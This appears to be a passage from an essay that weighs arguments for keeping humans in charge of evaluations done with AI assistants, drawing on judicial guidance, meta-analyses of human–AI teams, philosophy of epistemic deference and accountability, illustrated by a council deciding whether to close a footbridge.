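Guidance on which tasks to delegate is meant to prevent such cases. The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI to its judges in 2023 and revised it in 2025. Under the guidance, AI may be useful for summarising long texts, preparing presentations and administrative work such as writing emails, provided the judge checks the result. The guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that the judge can't verify independently. Judges remain personally responsible for everything issued in their name.

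The advice roughly separates clerical work from judgement, but it permits summarising, which involves some judgement. To check a summary for omissions, the judge still has to read the source, which cancels most of the time saved. The advice is safest for documents the judge has already read, where a summary serves as a reminder.

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators published a stricter guideline in 2025. Under it, arbitrators should not give up their decision-making powers to AI, and should avoid delegating legal analysis or the interpretation of facts to it if this could influence their decisions. They should verify AI output and take responsibility for the whole award. With the parties' agreement, the American service uses AI for this kind of legal analysis and interpretation of facts. Its arbitrators could follow the guideline more closely by reading the parties' submissions and writing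 a provisional verdict with reasons before they open the AI's draft.

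## Why the human should lead, and the case against

An arbitrator who writes a provisional verdict before reading the AI's draft takes longer, and the parties pay for the extra hours. Five arguments for accepting such costs recur in research on human–AI teaming (people and AI systems working together) and in the philosophy of expertise.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | People and machines make different mistakes. A person who sees the machine's answer can tell which of the two to follow. | A person with an assistant judges better than either alone. |
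| Accountability | A verdict that affects people requires reasons they can challenge. Only a person can answer for those reasons. | A person has to give the verdict and understand the reasons for it. |
| Understanding and autonomy | Nobody comes to understand a verdict by taking it on trust. Evaluations contain value judgements that belong to the evaluator. | The evaluator has to work through the reasons and make the value judgements. |
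| Independent checking | An assistant that checks itself repeats its own blind spots and applies its own flawed values. People's errors are at least partly different. | A person has to check the assistant's work. |
| Maintaining skill | Supervising an assistant takes skill at evaluating arguments. People who never evaluate arguments don't have that skill. | People have to keep evaluating arguments. |

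### Whether people and machines judge better together

The performance argument is the easiest to test. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary). A positive *g* means the combination did better.

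| People and AI together, compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the people | +0.46 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| Whichever was better alone, when choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Whichever was better alone, when creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |

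People usually did better with the AI's help, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so most of these losses happened with a human formally in charge.

One team used the same design for two tasks and found that adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy on one and raised it on the other. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the second premise of the performance argument tends to fail for the evaluators who most need help.

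Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reply that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the same studies and found that the typical one had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. When people got both explanations from the AI and feedback, the human and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.3). With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse (*g* = −0.31). The positive figure rests on only 24 results and is compatible with no gain. No study compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

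Experiments with newer AI systems show the same overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, producing 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.35). The margins of error in the two meta-analyses overlap, so this isn't evidence that the loss has grown. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

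The premise that people and machines make different mistakes holds up better. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, compared with 8.9% in the study by Xu and colleagues. However, the newer study excluded tasks that models found easy. Someone who always knew which answer to follow would have scored 78.0%.

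The researchers tried many rules for choosing between a person's answer and the AI's, and even the best rule for each set-up did 0.3 points worse on average than the better source alone. Help from the AI seemed to make people's answers less useful for correcting its mistakes. On questions Sonnet got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, while people who saw its three most likely answers were right 20.6% of the time.

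*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar limit mathematically. In its model, an assisted person can beat both the person alone and the AI alone only up to a certain level of AI capability. Beyond that level, people misuse the advice so much that it is better to use the AI alone. This upper limit falls as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's. When the overlap is large, there is also a minimum capability below which the AI's advice does more harm than good.

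Even a reliable gain from combining the two judgements wouldn't require a human lead, since a program could do the combining.

### Who can answer for the verdict

The café owner wants to know why the council closed the footbridge, and wants somebody to act if the reason is bad. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, describes a public agency that sends an applicant a clear and formally correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the agency framed the rule that way.

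One could object that an assistant can explain a closure at any hour, and more patiently than a tired councillor. The council can also take responsibility for the verdict as an institution, as a company does for its products, even if no one person has worked through the case.

Yao replies that displaying an explanation is different from giving a reason. A reason makes a decision answerable only if the people affected can test that reason and their challenge can have consequences. An assistant can't reopen the closure decision unless the council has given it that power. A spokesperson who doesn't understand the case can't tell whether the café owner has found a real mistake. Somebody must therefore both understand the case and have the authority to change the verdict.

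That person could be an appeals officer who took no part in the vote. Yao accepts that these abilities can be spread among the people affected, officials and professional communities, since nobody can understand everything. The accountability argument therefore requires a person who can examine the verdict and correct it, but that person need not have done every step or even reached the original verdict.

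### Deferring to those who know more

The idea that evaluators should understand their verdicts conflicts with how people acquire most of their beliefs. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observes that he believes countless things, including that smoking causes lung cancer, without having the evidence for them. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because if B has good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe something, B has good reason to believe it too, even if B couldn't follow A's reasons.

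Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. Just collecting the data took physicists roughly 50 person-years. No member of the team could have done the experiment alone, and many contributors to such papers don't know how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. He concludes that it is "sometimes irrational to think for oneself". A layperson may raise objections, but has to let the expert judge whether they are any good. On this view, a councillor who can't assess timber should accept the engineer's opinion of the beams, even if an objection to it still seems convincing.

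Hardwig allows exceptions to deferring to experts when an expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These exceptions resemble Walton's critical question about trustworthiness. Such doubts matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument directly. If the experts disagree and there is no way to rank them, the layperson should suspend judgement where possible.

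*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out a parallel view about machines called AI preemptionism. It holds that when an AI system is a recognised and reliable authority in some field, users should replace their own reasons with its verdict. If they only add the verdict to their own reasons, their weaker judgement will sometimes overrule the better one.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have this kind of authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that accurate AI systems have genuine expertise. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) argues that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that it may even be both an expert and an instrument. This dispute may matter less to the councillor than it seems. People trust a strain gauge without considering it an expert, because they have good reason to think its readings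 are right.

Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, accepts that experts are more reliable but argues that deference alone can't provide understanding. In his example, a student named Dana believes a rule of logic because her professor told her it was correct. Later she works through it and sees why it holds. She already had a true belief, and probably knowledge, but now she also understands the rule.

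Understanding also helps people deal with new evidence. In Matheson's example, a reliable source tells Bill that butter is healthier than margarine. Bill then hears that certain studies were flawed, but can't tell whether his source relied on them. A councillor who knows only the assistant's verdict would be in the same position if an inspection firm admitted its instruments were faulty. The councillor could ask the assistant again, but would first have to realise that the news might matter.

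Matheson adds that people can think for themselves and still defer. Dana could work through the rule, get a different answer and sensibly conclude that she had made a mistake. The value of understanding is therefore a reason for the councillor to work through the case, but not to overrule a better judge of timber.

Hardwig's argument doesn't cover value judgements, such as how much risk the town should accept, because he limits it to claims for which there is evidence and refers to moral reasoning as a dialogue among presumed equals. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, describes the resulting difficulty for public decision-makers, who can't avoid depending on experts even though deference tends to close off debate. He adds that demanding that everyone master every field isn't a satisfactory answer. Councillors can reduce the difficulty by deferring to experts on the decay while continuing to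 argue about the detour.

An assistant might still handle the values better than a councillor. It could predict residents' priorities from thousands of comments, while the councillor may have spoken to only a dozen people and has a personal stake as the café's owner. Koon (2025), in *Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence*, lists biases and short-sightedness among the reasons to doubt human control, and notes that although AI often can't be trusted with our decisions, "neither can we". Koon proposes "preconclusive" help, in which the AI supplies information and ways of reasoning but no solution.

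A prediction of what residents want is useful evidence, but it doesn't give the assistant authority to decide for them. Residents elected the councillor to make that choice, and they can vote the councillor out if they dislike it. This reply depends on the councillor holding elected office, so it is weaker for a private evaluator, though anyone judging an argument for their own purposes has an even clearer claim to use their own values.

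### Whether one machine can check another

Suppose the assistant leans towards closure because its maker fears lawsuits. If the councillor asks it to review its own verdict, it will probably lean the same way again. A different model might not help much. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. In the study by Shi, Christ and colleagues, the correlation between errors was 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and 0.41 for people and a model. People were a more independent check, but still made many of the same mistakes.

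Agreement among models can therefore be misleading. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each classify 86 research papers twice, without the full texts, for an audit reported in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*. All four runs agreed on the kind of human group studied in 59 of the papers, but for 20 of those 59 (34%), their label differed from the one the researchers chose after reading the whole paper. Much of the problem was probably missing information, which would also affect a council of four models given the same incomplete summary.

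People are often poor checkers. Working alone, they also got wrong nearly two thirds of the questions Sonnet got wrong, and on 15.5% of all questions they were wrong and Sonnet was right. If their answers automatically replaced the model's, accuracy would fall.

A check doesn't have to decide the verdict, though. If the councillor and the assistant disagree about the beams, the council can ask a second engineer. People were also good at some of the most important checks. Working alone, they recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans as unsafe, compared with 81.2% when they saw the model's likeliest answers. This doesn't prove that seeing the answers caused the difference, but it is a reason to have people check before they see the assistant's view. The checker could be a clerk or an outside auditor, so this argument supports having an independent human check more than it supports having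 a human lead.

### Keeping the skill to supervise

Someone who has never evaluated an argument will find it hard to tell a good evaluation from one that is merely fluent. There is little direct evidence that experienced evaluators lose their skill by delegating, but it is plausible that people get worse at things they stop doing.

But many lost skills don't matter. Yao mentions that most people no longer grind grain or calculate with logarithm tables. If the assistant evaluates arguments better than anyone, a supervisor who is worse at it may add nothing. People could also practise on old cases, as pilots practise in simulators, while the assistant handles the real ones.

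Yao replies that a task can become obsolete while the judgement people gained from it remains useful. A doctor may no longer calculate by hand but still has to notice when a number is clinically implausible. Each successful delegation removes a chance to practise that judgement, and the loss is easy to overlook because it appears only when someone has to challenge or repair the system. Yao calls this *capacity dissolution*, in which the work continues to be done well while the people responsible for it become unable to explain or contest it.

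Practice on old cases would address much of this concern, especially if councillors had to defend their verdicts to one another. So the argument is a good reason to practise regularly, but a weaker reason to have a person lead every evaluation.

### Teammate or tool

Researchers who want people to stay in control disagree about what to call the AI. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers "supertool" to "teammate". According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the debate, he associates teammates with shared goals and agency spread across the team, which makes it unclear who is responsible. A supertool implies predictable results and a person in control. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) also quotes his worry that the word "teammate" encourages designers to imitate people instead of exploiting what computers do differently. He usually aims for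 high levels of both automation and human control.

Critics reply that the examples used to defend the tool metaphor are too simple to represent the work people want AI teammates for, which is demanding and involves many things happening at once. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) also argues that teammates don't have to be equals, since members of human teams differ in authority and responsibility, and that an AI teammate shouldn't take control from a person.

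Both sides therefore want a human in charge, but calling the machine a teammate or a tool doesn't guarantee that. A junior clerk can be a valued member of the council's team without a vote. SCHUFA's credit score was a tool, but in practice it determined who got a loan.

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) find that the usual definitions of a human–AI team don't clearly distinguish a teammate from a tool. They sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team. In one paper, a person and an AI used facial recognition to decide who could enter a building. In another, two people and an AI took aerial reconnaissance photographs.

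Their account of leadership is more informative than either label. An outside manager may lead the team, one member may lead throughout, members may take turns leading, or several may lead at once. A councillor who sets the question and the standards leads throughout. If the assistant chooses which questions to ask and the councillor gives the verdict, they take turns leading, whatever the council calls the assistant.

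### What studies of human–AI teams measured

The loose use of "team" also affects the evidence. In their 2026 audit, Shi, Wang and colleagues read in full 86 of the 419 papers their search found. Based on titles and abstracts, 74 had looked like direct evidence about people working with AI. After the full reading, 36 of those no longer counted as core evidence, for example because they were theoretical or didn't say enough about who worked with whom. Four papers that had looked marginal were added to the core evidence.

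The largest group, 27 papers, studied one person with one AI. Another 23 studied several people working as peers. Of the one-person papers, 14 used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for their results. For example, an experiment on endoscopists who watched videos with AI support can show how doctors use advice, but not whether AI improves coordination on a ward. A simulation with four-person intensive-care teams might show that.

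Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. This matters for a council because advice that only one councillor sees may influence that councillor's vote, while members can argue about advice on a shared screen. If a manager can see it too, councillors may worry that they will have to justify every disagreement with the AI.

The papers also offer little evidence on accountability. Of the 50 papers on one person with an AI or on groups of peers, seven described their results in terms such as accountability, oversight or responsibility. Shi, Wang and colleagues add that a log of the AI's output doesn't create accountability unless someone can use it to question, correct or justify a decision.

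The researchers chose the papers to cover varied situations, so these proportions don't describe the whole field. The papers were also hard to classify. Before settling their differences, one pair of coders agreed on the type of human group in 9 of 16 papers and another pair in 7 of 15. Even so, a finding about "human–AI teams" may not apply to a council, because the experiment may have involved only one person using a computer.

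### The case against a human lead

If the assistant judges structural safety better than any councillor, people who cross the footbridge have a strong interest in the council following the assistant's advice. If a councillor overrules a correct warning and the footbridge collapses, the injured will take no comfort in knowing that the councillor reached an independent verdict and could explain it.

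Overrides become harder to justify as the assistant improves. If it gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 arguments and gets 95 right, each override of a wrong verdict gains one correct answer, and each override of a right verdict loses one. A person who overrides ten verdicts, including all five mistakes, still ends up with 95 correct. If only two of the ten overrides are correct, the total falls to 89. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are correct, and mistakes get harder to find as they become rarer.

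Deferring to the assistant would also be nothing new. Councils close bridges on an engineer's advice without redoing the calculations, and few people think this ends local democracy. Anyone who accepts deference to the engineer but rejects it for a more accurate machine has to explain why the two cases differ.

Putting humans in charge only on paper may be worse than not putting them in charge at all. If councillors approve almost every one of the assistant's verdicts after a glance, their names go in the minutes, but the people who built the assistant and chose its thresholds largely determine the outcome. The councillors become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for decisions they barely control, and residents bring their questions to people who can't answer them. Calling the process automated would at least be honest, and in Britain it could give some people the right to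 demand human intervention.

These points make a strong case for following the machine on questions of fact, provided that someone has tested it on similar cases. They are weaker when the verdict depends partly on values. Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison covers only the kinds of performance researchers measured, and they accept that there can be legal, ethical or safety reasons to involve humans. The objection to a nominal lead is also an objection to pretending that the councillor leads, which the council can address either by admitting that the machine decides or by giving the councillor the time and information to lead.

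### If the assistant is more accurate at every step

Yao considers an AI that does every specified task flawlessly but has no authority to decide which purposes matter or who must answer for the result. Much the same issue arises if we assume only that the assistant is more accurate than the evaluator at every step that has a right answer.

The performance argument then mostly fails. It can still hold if the assistant is better only on average, because people may do better in cases that can be identified in advance. Jain and colleagues found that people did better on sentences where their AI had low confidence. Once the assistant is better in every identifiable kind of case, overriding it on a factual question can be expected to lower accuracy.

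Independent checks are still necessary to establish that the assistant is more accurate, since its own claim to be so isn't proof. After thorough testing, routine human checks of its facts would add little. But tests against known answers can't show whether it gives the detour too little weight, so people would still have to examine its priorities.

The argument from accountability still holds, because even when a verdict is correct, the café owner may have nobody who can explain or reconsider it. The argument from understanding holds only in part. A councillor's wish to understand the beams wouldn't justify delaying an urgent closure, though it would still be a reason to study the case afterwards. The council should still make the value judgements, since being good at estimating decay doesn't give the assistant the right to decide how much risk children should run. Councillors would have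 to maintain the skills for these remaining tasks, but could leave load calculations to the assistant and a few specialists.

The council could try to settle the values in advance. It might adopt a rule that any footbridge with more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of collapse must close, and let the assistant apply it. People would then control the standard without deciding each case. This could work well for footbridges like those the council had in mind when it wrote the rule. But if closing a footbridge would send children across a main road, somebody who understands the purpose of the rule has to notice and be able to make an exception.
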